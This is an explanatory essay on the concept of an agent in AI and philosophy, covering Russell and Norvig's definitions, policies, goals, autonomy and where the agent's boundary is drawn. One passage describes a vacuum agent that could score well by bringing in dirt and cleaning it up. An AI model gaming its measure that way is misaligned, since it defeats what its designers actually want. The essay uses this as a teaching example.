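# What makes something an agent: perception, action and the role of goals

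## The question and the terms it needs

*Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on that environment through effectors. In philosophy, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, which can be understood broadly or narrowly. In the broad sense, anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent, so agents are nearly everywhere. In the narrow sense, which is more usual, agents are beings that perform intentional actions. Russell and Norvig's definition falls somewhere between the two because it requires sensors and effectors but not intention.

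The definition also requires no goal. A person, a chess program and a thermostat all take something in from their surroundings and do something in return, so it covers all of them. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the textbook, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. Yet people usually explain what these things do by their goals, which the definition leaves out, and rarely by their sensors and effectors. The person crosses the street to greet a friend, the program gives up a knight to force checkmate, and the thermostat switches the heater on to keep the room at 20 degrees. The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, likewise says that a thermostat pursues a temperature and a chess engine pursues checkmate, while a human being chooses goals, revises them and pursues them for years. Levine adds that when an AI agent books the wrong flight,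 even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

Many other definitions include goals. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) requires "perception, action, and goal-directedness", and cites a rough consensus that an agent does something by itself according to certain goals or norms. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven earlier characterisations of agents. Four mention an objective outright, a fifth refers to target configurations, and a sixth lists what a goal-directed system needs. Russell and Norvig themselves write elsewhere that AI systems "create and pursue goals", as quoted in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026).

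*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that "agent" still has no standard definition in AI research. OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent sort the features people associate with agents into five dimensions. Goal-directed behaviour and interaction with an environment are separate dimensions, so a system could have much of one and little of the other.

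### A mouse, a corridor and four policies

The terms are easiest to learn from an example small enough to write out in full, such as this one from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be to the left or to the right. The mouse senses which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right.

The **environment** is whatever lies outside the agent's boundary and exchanges inputs and outputs with the agent. For the mouse, that means the corridor and the cheese. Someone has to draw the boundary, and there can be more than one sensible place for it. If it encloses only the thermostat on the wall, the heater belongs to the environment, but if it encloses both, the heater is an effector, the part through which the agent acts.

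A **percept** is what the agent's sensors deliver at one moment. The mouse can receive two percepts, "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right". The **percept sequence** is the history of percepts so far. For this mouse, it has a single entry. An **action** is what the agent does through its effectors. The mouse has two actions, moving left and moving right.

A **policy** is the complete mapping from percept sequences to actions, which Russell and Norvig call the agent function. On any one run the cheese is on only one side, but the policy also specifies what the mouse would have done if the cheese had been on the other. A policy is deterministic if the mouse always responds to the same percept with the same action. With two possible percepts and two possible actions for each, there are 2 × 2 = 4 deterministic policies.

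| Policy | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right | Chance of getting the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the cheese | moves left | moves right | 1 |
| Away from the cheese | moves right | moves left | 0 |
| Always left | moves left | moves left | 1/2 |
| Always right | moves right | moves right | 1/2 |

Such tables grow quickly. Suppose the mouse makes two runs, with the cheese placed anew for each, and remembers where the cheese was on the first run. A policy then needs an entry for each of the two histories of length one and the four of length two. With two options for each of these six entries, there are 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies.

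An observer cannot identify the mouse's policy from a single run. If the cheese is on the left and the mouse goes left, both the "toward" policy and "always left" fit. The two policies differ only when the cheese is on the right. Each side is equally likely, so an observer will usually see such a run soon. The chance that ten runs in a row all put the cheese on the left is 1 in 1,024. Policies can also be random. MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that heads toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and an observer would need many runs to distinguish that from a probability of 0.7.

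None of this has yet involved a goal. Someone with no idea that mice like cheese could have drawn up the same table.

A **goal** is a state or outcome toward which behaviour is directed, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. Here the goal is most obviously having the cheese. A **utility function** is more general. It gives each outcome a number, so that outcomes can be ranked and traded off. MacDermott and colleagues assign +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. Averaged over the two equally likely positions, the "toward" policy scores 1, "away" scores −1, and each of the one-sided policies scores 0. The mouse that heads toward the cheese four times in five scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The exact numbers matter little. Kenton and colleagues use 1 for the cheese and 0 otherwise for a similar mouse on slippery ice. With those numbers the four policies score 1, 0, 1/2 and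 1/2, which puts them in the same order.

A goal divides outcomes into those that achieve it and those that don't, so when there are only two outcomes, a goal and a utility function are nearly equivalent. With more outcomes, they can differ. In Russell and Norvig's example of an automated taxi, many routes reach the passenger's destination and so achieve the goal, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. A utility function can rank those routes and specify how much safety to give up to save a minute.

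### Two explanations of one turn to the left

Suppose the cheese is on the left and the mouse moves left. Why did it?

One answer is that the mouse went left to get the cheese, which it had smelled on that side. This is a **goal explanation**, which accounts for behaviour by what it is for, given what the system can detect and do. What the mouse can detect is part of the explanation because, without a sense of smell, its wish for cheese would explain a left turn no better than a right one.

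Another answer is that molecules from the cheese reached receptors in the mouse's nose, the receptors sent signals to the brain, further signals went down to the legs, and muscles contracted. This is a **mechanistic explanation**, which explains behaviour by describing the parts and processes that produce it. A complete one would be much longer, and nobody can give one for a real mouse.

The two answers concern the same event, and we can accept both. The goal explanation mentions the cheese but no neurons, while the mechanistic explanation describes neurons and could be complete without mentioning that the mouse ends up fed.

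The two explanations also differ in how widely they apply. Imagine a wheeled toy with a chemical sensor on each side, wired to the motors so that the toy rolls toward whichever side smells more strongly of cheese. The toy and the mouse have the same policy but different agent programs, which are the concrete mechanisms that produce a policy. A mechanistic explanation of the mouse is therefore useless for the toy. The goal explanation would carry over almost word for word, as "the toy went left to get the cheese." Many people will be reluctant to say this, and reasonably so, but it isn't obvious whether they are reluctant to call the toy an agent, to accept the sentence as an explanation, or to credit the toy with a goal.

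### Three questions

The question *What counts as an agent?* is one of classification. All four policies in the table belong to an animal with a nose and legs, but in the "always left" mouse, the nose makes no difference to what the legs do. A definition that draws a line between agents and non-agents has to include that mouse or leave it out. Other definitions treat agency as a matter of degree. Lassiter and Bent work with degrees of "agenticness", and Levine, who also thinks agency comes in degrees, asks what increases between the thermostat and the human being.

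*What explains an agent's behaviour?* Classifying something as an agent does not answer this question. A person can agree that a thermostat is an agent and still explain everything it does by the bending of a metal strip. Explanations by goals and by mechanisms may also be compatible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that explaining an action by its reasons makes it intelligible by revealing the agent's goal or intention. On the standard theory, those reasons work through mental states such as desires and beliefs, which cause the action. A goal explanation of a human action would then be one kind of causal explanation. On non-causal theories, it is not, but most philosophers in the field reject those theories.

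*When is anyone entitled to say that a system has a goal?* This is a question about evidence, and it matters because people attribute goals so freely. The psychologists Heider and Simmel showed viewers a short film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. In one experiment, they asked 34 people to write down what happened. *Agent tracking*, a paper on how people identify agents, reports that all but one described the shapes as living agents or persons with mental states. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of this research, reports that viewers saw a fight when one triangle vibrated close to another. The original 1944 report, *A Study of Apparent Behavior*, explains that the shapes were pieces of cardboard on a sheet of glass, which somebody moved a short distance after each exposure of the film.

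The viewers may have been describing a story, as people do when they talk about a cartoon, which would not be a mistake. But the result means that the ease of describing something in terms of a goal is poor evidence that it has one. Better evidence is hard to specify. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a theorist studying a robot that someone else designed, for a purpose the theorist may not know. The theorist asks whether the robot's actions are consistent with trying to achieve a particular goal, and allows that several goals may fit. For current AI systems, *Can AI systems have free will?* reports the more specific objection that a system's outputs may not accurately reflect stable internal states that play the role of beliefs, in which case the usual talk of what the system believes would lack support.

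These questions are easy to confuse, even in careful writing. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) observes that there is no specific threshold at which an increasingly intelligent robot becomes an agent, but that it becomes more and more useful to describe the robot by its goals instead of by the physical laws of its mechanical structure. The observation shifts from what the robot is to which description of it is useful. The introduction to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* combines even more of these questions. It takes agency to be the capacity for intentional action, takes intentional action to be action that mental states such as goals can explain, and then asks when anyone is justified in ascribing those states.

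*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues against inferring agency only from outward behaviour, because behaviour then becomes the marker of agency and a system that merely mimics an agent will pass for one. This objection has force only for someone who already thinks that agency involves more than behaviour. A reader who accepts Russell and Norvig's definition can reply that the mimic is an agent because it perceives and acts, and that whether it has goals is a separate question.

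There is a serious case for treating at least some of these questions as one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that ascribing agency and ascribing mental states are justified together or not at all, and that successful prediction is the test for both. Most defenders of the standard theory of action presume instead that the ascription is appropriate only if the system has the right internal states with the right contents, however well the predictions go. Treating the questions as one from the start therefore takes Dennett's side. His view treats the wheeled toy and the mouse alike as far as predicting this one turn is concerned, but on the other view they may differ, and someone would have to look inside them to find out.

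## An agent as something with sensors and effectors

Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it.

The word "anything" in the definition doesn't restrict what an agent is made of or where it came from. A human agent has eyes and ears for sensors, and hands, legs and a mouth for effectors. A robot has cameras and motors. A software agent's percepts and actions are strings of bits, so it needs no moving parts. Russell and Norvig argue that the complexity of an environment matters more than whether it is real or artificial, though they expect some readers to object that keyboard input and characters on a screen don't make a real environment. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in the physical world, but its designers can assume that the lighting never changes, and it can only accept or reject each part.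 A program that flies a detailed simulation of a 747 has a much harder task, even though its environment is artificial.

For Russell and Norvig, "perceiving" needs to mean only that an agent's sensors deliver something its next action can depend on. The word may suggest conscious experience, but the examples show that they don't require it, since a pressure reading in a refinery counts as a percept.

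The agent also has to act on the same environment that it perceives, so its actions can change what it perceives later, as when a driver turns the wheel and sees a different road. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (4th ed., 2021) adds that the environment could be the entire universe, but in practice it is the part whose state the designer cares about.

### "Can be viewed as"

This phrase makes agency depend partly on the person doing the analysis. Russell and Norvig intend the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Their example is a clock, which a person can think of as an inanimate object or as a simple agent. As an agent, a clock moves its hands, and for most clocks that is always the right action. Its percept sequence is empty, since nothing outside should affect what it does. A table of its behaviour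 would need only one row, because the clock moves its hands on by one step whatever has happened.

Russell and Norvig call the clock "a kind of degenerate agent". A strict reader could object that a thing without percepts doesn't perceive its environment, and so fails the definition. The chapter doesn't settle this, and if the notion of an agent is only a tool, not much depends on it. Russell and Norvig are more interested in whether the clock acts rationally. If its owner takes it from California to Australia, the right action would be to turn itself back six hours. Nobody is upset when it doesn't, because it has no sensors that could detect the journey. They conclude that the clock acts rationally, given what it can perceive.

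In the newest edition, Russell and Norvig use a hand-held calculator instead. They say a person could view it as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. So the definition allows the description, but the description is worth using only when it is useful. There is a separate dispute about whether a definition that includes clocks and calculators is too broad.

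Whether we treat something as an agent sometimes has practical consequences. An automated taxi, for example, has to predict what the vehicle next to it will do. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig ask whether the taxi must treat that vehicle as an agent, or can treat it as an object that obeys the laws of physics, like leaves blowing in the wind. Their answer depends on whether the vehicle's behaviour is best described as maximising a performance measure whose value depends on what the taxi does. A chess opponent clearly meets this condition. The definition of an agent doesn't mention goals, but Russell and Norvig's criterion for when to treat something as an agent relies on something close to a goal.

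### The vacuum world

An agent's choice of action can depend only on its built-in knowledge and what it has perceived so far, so a mapping from percept sequences to actions completely describes its behaviour. In the notation of slides that accompany Russell and Norvig, this mapping is a policy f: P* → A, where P* is the set of percept sequences and A is the set of actions. An experimenter could in principle find the policy by giving the agent every possible percept sequence and recording what it does.

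The later editions illustrate this with a robotic vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. Its sensors tell it which square it is in and whether there is dirt there, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 possible percepts. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple policy is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. Russell and Norvig write out the start of its table:

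| What the agent has perceived so far | What it does next |
|---|---|
| Dirt in A | sucks it up |
| Dirt in B | sucks it up |
| No dirt in A | moves right |
| No dirt in B | moves left |
| No dirt in A, twice running | moves right |
| No dirt in A, then dirt in A | sucks it up |

The table needs an entry for every percept sequence the agent could have. There are 4 sequences of length one, 4² = 16 of length two and 4³ = 64 of length three, so a life of three steps takes 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 entries. In general, a life of T steps with |P| possible percepts takes |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ entries. With four percepts, the sum is (4ᵀ⁺¹ − 4)/3, which is 1,398,100 for ten steps. Russell and Norvig later judge this agent over 1,000 steps, for which the number of entries has 603 digits.

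Many of these entries normally go unused. The fifth row of the table, for example, matters only if a move fails, because an agent with this policy moves right as soon as it finds A clean and should never still be in A at the next step. If moves always work, clean squares stay clean and the agent may start in either square, then only 18 of the 84 sequences can occur. The policy still specifies an action for the other 66, just as the mouse's policy covered the side without the cheese.

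The size of the table also depends heavily on the sensors. An exercise in the 1995 edition puts a vacuum cleaner on a grid of four squares, with one sensor each for bumps, dirt and the home square. Each sensor reads 0 or 1, which makes eight possible percepts. The cleaner never needs more than nine actions, yet its table has 153,391,688 entries. Russell and Norvig point out that the agent doesn't need the bump and home sensors if its designer arranges the moves well. That leaves two percepts and a table of at most 1,022 entries.

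Russell and Norvig estimate that a lookup table for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, or roughly 10¹⁵⁴, because a typical position offers around 35 legal moves and a game lasts around 100 moves, counting both sides. Later editions of their book put the number at 10¹⁵⁰ or more and compare it with the fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For an hour of driving, they estimate that the images from a single camera would require a table with more than 10⁶⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ entries.

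Nobody could store such a table, no designer would have time to fill it in, and an agent that tried to learn the entries from experience would never finish. Russell and Norvig still insist that an agent with the right table would do what its designers want. They think we need to understand why an agent that reasons can do better, rather than just dismiss the table-driven agent as unintelligent. Whether a table-driven agent could have a goal depends on what goals are, not on the size of the table.

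### A few lines in place of a table

The practical alternative is an agent program, which computes each action when the agent needs it. The program runs on what Russell and Norvig call the architecture, meaning the computing device together with its sensors and effectors. Unlike the policy, the program receives only the current percept, so it has to store any earlier percepts that matter.

The program for the two-square world is very short. If the square is dirty, it returns "suck". Otherwise it returns "right" in square A and "left" in square B. The policy depends only on the current square and whether it is dirty, so the program has to handle four cases instead of 4ᵀ for a history of length T.

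Russell and Norvig's example in the 1995 edition is the square-root key on a calculator. The percept is a number x, which the user types in, and the right action is to display a positive number z whose square equals x to about 15 decimal places. Engineers and schoolchildren used to look such numbers up in long printed tables. The program uses Newton's method instead. It starts with z = 1 and repeatedly replaces z with

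z − (z² − x)/(2z)

until z² is within 10⁻¹⁵ of x. For x = 1.1, the first round gives 1.05, the second gives about 1.0488095 and the third gives 1.0488088482, which is already correct to ten decimal places. The same few lines work for every other positive number.

Most tables can't be replaced by a short program. With four possible actions, there are 4⁸⁴, or 2¹⁶⁸, ways to fill in the 84 entries of the three-step vacuum table. A machine with n bits of program storage can hold any one of at most 2ⁿ different programs, so a machine with 100 bits can implement only a tiny fraction of those policies. Short programs exist for the square-root table and the vacuum table because both are highly regular. Russell and Norvig describe the key challenge for AI as finding out how to produce rational behaviour from a "smallish program" instead of a vast table. They believe that AI can do for intelligent behaviour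 in general what Newton did for square roots.

Different programs can produce the same policy, as with the mouse and the wheeled toy. A calculator that looks up square roots in a stored table would display the same digits as one that uses Newton's method, though perhaps at a different speed.

### Who sets the standard

Nothing so far determines which way of filling in the table is best. Russell and Norvig judge this by a performance measure, a standard of success that outside observers set and apply to the agent. They reject the alternative of asking the agent how happy it is with its own performance, because some agents couldn't answer and others would delude themselves, as humans notoriously do when they decide they never wanted what they failed to get.

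The observers choose the measure, and they can choose badly. Suppose they score a vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. An agent could get an excellent score by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleaning it up. The observers wanted a clean floor, which is harder to measure than a weight of dirt. The later editions give the general rule that designers should base the measure on what they want in the environment rather than on how they think the agent should behave.

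A rational agent, in Russell and Norvig's sense, chooses the action it can expect to maximise the performance measure, given its percept sequence and built-in knowledge. Rationality therefore depends on expected rather than actual results. In their example, a man sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic and starts to cross, but a cargo door falls from a passing airliner and kills him. Crossing was still rational, because he could not have foreseen the door. If he had crossed without looking and been hit by a truck, his choice would have been irrational, because crossing blind is too risky and looking first would have improved his prospects.

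Whether an agent is rational also depends on how its performance is measured. In the two-square world, if the agent scores one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps and both squares start clean, the simple policy scores 2,000, and no policy can do better. If each move also loses a point, the same policy scores only 1,000, because the agent keeps moving between the two clean squares. An agent that checked the other square once and then stayed there would score 1,999. The first agent is therefore no longer rational under the new scoring, even though its policy and program haven't changed.

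The 1995 edition uses the word "goals" for this external standard. Russell and Norvig tell designers to begin with a PAGE description of the agent's percepts, actions, goals and environment. For a refinery controller, the goals are to maximise purity, yield and safety. In a footnote, they add that the goals "do not necessarily have to be represented within the agent" and describe the measure by which people will judge the design. Later in the chapter, they also use the word for information that some agent programs store and use, so a reader who misses the difference could easily conclude that every agent in the book contains a goal.

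*CS3243, Solutions for Tutorial 1*, a set of model answers from a course at the National University of Singapore, similarly distinguishes a performance measure from a utility function. An outside observer uses the performance measure to evaluate how successful the agent is, while the agent uses a utility function to evaluate how desirable states are. A simple agent may have no explicit utility function.

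Russell and Norvig use the square-root program to show that an agent can perform well without explicit knowledge of its performance measure, but their vacuum program is a better example. The square-root program stops when z² is close enough to x, and that test is nearly the same as the performance measure. The vacuum program contains no score, no count of clean squares and no reference to a clean floor, yet it is perfectly rational under the original scoring.

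### A taxi at a junction

Russell and Norvig describe four designs for agent programs, using an automated taxi as their running example. At a junction, the taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on.

A *simple reflex agent* acts on the current percept using condition–action rules, such as "if the car in front is braking, then brake". These rules are quick and often sufficient, and people have them too, such as blinking when an object approaches. They fail when the current percept leaves out something that matters. If the vacuum cleaner loses its location sensor, its percept in a clean square doesn't indicate which way to go. A rule to go left will leave it stuck forever if it starts in A, as will a rule to go right if it starts in B. Choosing the direction by coin flip gets it to the other square in two steps on average.

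An *agent that keeps track of the world* stores information about what it can't currently see. On some older cars, a single image doesn't show whether the red lights at the back are brake lights or tail lights, so an automated taxi has to remember the previous image and check whether the lights have just come on. Before it changes lanes, it has to remember which cars were in the mirror. To keep this record up to date, the program needs information about how the world changes by itself and how its own actions affect it. For example, an overtaking car will usually be closer a moment later.

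Neither design helps the taxi much in choosing a turn at the junction. The taxi might have a record of every car's position in the city and still have no reason to turn left, because the correct turn depends on where the passenger wants to go. A rule such as "turn left at this junction" works for only one destination.

A *goal-based agent* stores a description of the situations it should bring about, such as a taxi being at its passenger's destination. For each action, the program predicts the result and checks whether it leads toward the goal. This may take a long search, since the taxi may have to make many turns before it arrives. Searching is slower than matching a rule, but the designer no longer has to work out the correct turn in advance.

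A goal-based agent is easier to adapt than a reflex agent when something changes. In a town with 1,000 junctions, any of which could be a destination, a reflex taxi, which works by rules, would need about 1,000 turning rules for each destination, or about a million in all. A goal-based taxi needs a map, a method for finding routes and one stored destination, and a new passenger changes only the destination. Russell and Norvig make the same point about rain. When the road is wet, a goal-based taxi can update its estimate of how well its brakes work, and all its behaviour that depends on braking changes accordingly. For a reflex taxi, somebody would have to rewrite many rules.

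The other designs could still, in principle, have the same policy as the goal-based taxi. If the taxi's percepts include the passenger's request, a large enough table could list the turn the goal-based taxi would make for every request at every junction. Storing the goal makes the program much smaller and easier to change, which is a very large engineering advantage for a taxi that has to work in a real city.

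A goal-based program compares its destination with the predicted results of its actions, so storing a destination also isn't enough to make a program goal-based. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig describe a taxi that keeps track of the world and has a rule to fill up with petrol on the way home unless the tank is at least half full. "Driving back home" is part of the taxi's internal state, since another taxi could be in exactly the same place but heading somewhere else. But the program only matches the phrase against the condition of a rule.

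A *utility-based agent* stores a utility function instead of a single goal. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten and 60 minutes otherwise, while the back roads always take 30. Both routes reach the destination, so a taxi that stores only the destination has no basis for choosing between them. A utility function can represent the passenger's preference. If the passenger minds every extra minute equally, the motorway is better, because it takes 24 minutes on average. If the passenger cares only about catching a train that leaves in 40 minutes, the back roads are better, because they always get there in time, while the motorway is too slow once in ten trips.

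Russell and Norvig describe a utility function as essentially an internalisation of the performance measure. If the two agree, an agent that maximises its utility is also rational by the external standard. But the two can differ. A taxi whose utility function counted only journey time could maximise its utility and still do badly on a performance measure that included passengers' comfort.

Learning can bring the two closer. A learning agent has a component called the critic, which measures the agent's performance against a fixed standard and sends the result to the rest of the program. A chess program needs this because perceiving that it has checkmated its opponent doesn't by itself indicate that checkmate is good. If the standard counts lost tips as a penalty, a taxi that receives no tips after a rough ride can learn to avoid violent manoeuvres. Russell and Norvig say designers should think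 of the standard as entirely outside the agent, because the agent must not adjust it to suit its own behaviour.

### Autonomy and the dung beetle

If a designer built in all of the taxi's knowledge before its first trip, the taxi would have little autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense. They call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, and they note that this is stronger than "not under the immediate control of a human". A clockmaker who knew that a customer would fly to Australia on a certain date could build in a mechanism to turn the hands back at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the clockmaker.

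The dung beetle is their example from nature. The beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs there, then fetches a ball of dung from a heap to plug the entrance. If somebody takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle walks on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest, without noticing that the ball is missing. Evolution built in the assumption that the ball would still be there. When nobody takes the ball, an observer could not distinguish this beetle from one that checked whether it had the ball.

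The later editions add the sphex wasp, which drags a paralysed caterpillar to its burrow and goes inside to check that all is well before it brings the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. It will repeat this dozens of times. Unlike the beetle, the wasp responds to the change by fetching the caterpillar back, but it can't learn that its plan is failing.

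The 1995 chapter conflates two ideas of autonomy. In one passage, an agent lacks autonomy if it doesn't need to pay attention to its percepts, which describes the clock. But Russell and Norvig also write that a table-driven agent has no autonomy at all. Such an agent consults its percepts at every step but has no way to change its responses. The newest edition is clearer because it contrasts the designer's prior knowledge with the agent's "own percepts and learning processes".

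Autonomy in this sense doesn't require an agent to choose its own goals. A vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt usually appears becomes more autonomous, but people still judge it by the same standard. An agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge would have to act at random, so Russell and Norvig recommend starting with some initial knowledge and the ability to learn, rather than complete autonomy. Evolution similarly gives animals enough reflexes to survive while they learn.

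### From PAGE to PEAS

Russell and Norvig's definition has hardly changed since 1995. The newest edition keeps the wording, including "can be viewed as", except that it has "actuators" instead of "effectors". The change probably came with the second edition in 2003, since lecture slides on the book from January 2004 already have "actuators".

The same slides replace the acronym PAGE with PEAS, for performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors. Dropping the G, for goals, matters more than changing effectors to actuators. The items that the 1995 edition listed as a refinery controller's goals now appear under its performance measure. The word "goal" can then be reserved for what a goal-based program stores, which removes most of the ambiguity addressed in the old footnote.

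The newest edition is also more explicit about whose standard the performance measure is. Russell and Norvig write that machines have no desires and preferences of their own, and that the measure is, at least initially, in the mind of the designer or the users. Humans do have their own preferences, so they are rational to the extent that they succeed by those preferences.

The opening chapter of the same edition describes an agent as "just something that acts". The remark about agents that "create and pursue goals" comes from that chapter's list of further things people expect of computer agents, such as adapting to change. The formal definition in the second chapter doesn't repeat the remark, which can be mistaken for part of a definition when quoted out of context.

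In a larger revision, Russell and Norvig use the preface to the newest edition to drop the assumption in earlier editions that the human designers would supply a fixed objective. They drop it because people find it hard to state completely what they want. For example, a self-driving car with safety as its strict goal would have to stay in the garage. The agent may now be uncertain about the true objective and have to learn about it from people. If a taxi blows its horn continuously to warn pedestrians that it is coming, people will cover their ears, swear at it and possibly cut the wires to the horn, and the taxi can use these reactions as evidence to correct its utility function.

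## What the definition counts as an agent

A payroll program reads the hours that employees worked, calculates their wages, prints the payslips and stops. Few people would call it an agent, but Franklin and Graesser (1996) argue in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that Russell and Norvig's definition includes it, along with all other software. They count whatever provides input and receives output as the environment, receiving input as sensing, and producing output as acting. A program that takes no input, such as one that prints the digits of pi, is as doubtful a case as the textbook's clock, but most programs take some input.

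Russell and Norvig can't easily reject these readings, because they accept strings of bits as percepts and actions. But if every program is an agent, calling a program an agent gives no information about it.

Adding goals to the definition doesn't obviously help. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab defined autonomous agents as systems that sense and act autonomously in a complex, dynamic environment, and by doing so achieve the goals they were designed for. Franklin and Graesser aren't sure that this excludes the payroll program, which was also designed for a goal, paying people the right amount.

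"Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" defines an "autonomous agent" as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and thereby affects what it senses later. The paper rules out a payroll program because the payslips it prints this month normally don't affect the hours it reads next month, and because it "goes into a coma" between runs until somebody calls it again. A thermostat passes, because switching on the heater warms the room and changes its next reading. A spell checker that runs once over a finished document usually fails, but one that watches a person type and corrects mistakes immediately might pass.

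Real payroll programs are harder to exclude. Tax often depends on earnings so far that year, so a program may add each month's pay to a running total and read the total back a month later. Its output then affects its later input. The program could also start itself on a certain day of the month, which would give it some continuity over time. Franklin and Graesser raise the possibility of a self-starting payroll program against a different definition.

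The payroll program also meets the remaining condition, having an agenda, because Franklin and Graesser allow an agenda to consist of goals that a designer built in, and the program has such goals. They have to allow this for the thermostat to qualify. They could still exclude the payroll program by saying that the running total is its own memory, so reading it isn't sensing. But whether the file with the total belongs to the program or to its environment depends on where someone draws the boundary.

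### What a broad tool costs

Russell and Norvig can reply that the notion of an agent is only a tool for analysing systems, as they say in a passage that Franklin and Graesser quote. Physicists use "body" just as broadly, for a planet or a grain of sand, and nobody objects that mechanics doesn't separate bodies from everything else. Similarly, we can sensibly describe the payroll program's percepts, actions and policy. Franklin and Graesser partly agree. They expect their own definition to fail in borderline cases, and they admit that it covers too many things to be useful without further restrictions.

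The reply is reasonable, but it leaves people to judge when the tool is worth using. *Intelligent agents: theory and practice* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) discusses an example from the computer scientist Shoham. Someone could coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. Most adults would find this absurd. Shoham explains that the description "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical account of the switch.

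Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description treats it as having beliefs, desires and the like. This excludes a light switch. However, they observe that the more we know about a system, the less we need such descriptions, so the same device could be an agent for a child but not for an electrician. They think a full technical description of a complicated system, such as a computer, may be impractical to use even for someone who has it.

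The broad definition also causes problems for people who use the word to classify systems. Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term, and Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that something like this has happened. Bent compares two papers from the same AI conference, one in which the agents are language models that work together on medical decisions and another in which they are systems that learn to play hide-and-seek by trial and error. Bent adds that tests of "AI agents" measure different things because the people who design them have different ideas of what an agent is. A law about agents in Russell and Norvig's sense would cover payroll software and thermostats, which probably no legislature would want. People who write laws or tests therefore need a narrower definition.

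### One robot vacuum, two boundaries

The definition also doesn't specify where an agent ends. In Russell and Norvig's example of a robot vacuum that cleans two squares, the agent could be the software alone or the whole machine.

| | Line around the software | Line around the whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The room, plus the wheels, motors, sensors and battery | The room |
| Percepts | Electrical signals from the sensors and battery | Dirt under the machine, walls that it touches |
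| Actions | Commands to the motors | Rolling across the floor, sucking up dirt |
| A low battery | Something the agent perceives | A change inside the agent |
| A jammed wheel | The agent acts, but its environment doesn't respond as usual | The agent fails to move |

The choice of where to draw the line around the agent can change the policy as well as the labels. Suppose a robot vacuum's program sucks whenever it receives the signal for dirt, but the sensor misses dirt one time in ten. If the agent is the software, the percept is the signal and the policy is deterministic, since the dirt signal always leads to sucking. If the agent is the whole machine, the percept is the dirt itself, and the same robot has a random policy because it sucks up dirt with probability 0.9 and otherwise drives away from it.

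Whether a policy is random can depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. A vacuum without a location sensor does better if it uses a random-number generator to choose its direction. If the generator is part of the agent, the policy is random. If it is part of the environment, its output is another percept, and the policy is a deterministic rule to go left on one number and right on another.

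The boundary also affects judgements of rationality, because Russell and Norvig judge an agent by what it has perceived. When the sensor misses some dirt, the software has no sign of it and may be acting rationally by moving on, but the machine as a whole has driven away from dirt directly under it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites a more general result by Jiang (2019), who showed that even the optimal policy can depend on the boundary.

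Whether a program counts as one agent or several can also depend on where we draw the boundary. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that looked after the files on a Unix computer. One part wandered through the directories, another compressed files, another made backups, and another put Sumpy to sleep when the computer was busy. Each part meets their definition on its own, so they call Sumpy both an agent and a system of agents.

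### Does agency depend on a frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that the boundary is only one of several choices an observer has to make. They use "agency" more narrowly than Russell and Norvig do, to mean a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They list four conditions for agency and claim that whether a system meets each one depends on a choice.

1. An agent has to be separate from its surroundings, but there are usually several plausible boundaries. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of what the person acts and observes with.
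2. An agent has to be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to be, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not. To make this precise, someone has to choose the variables for a causal model. Kenton and colleagues, who developed a method for finding agents in such models, say that its results are relative to that choice.
3. An agent has to have a goal. But someone could say that a broken thermostat, which always sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens, has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. An observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
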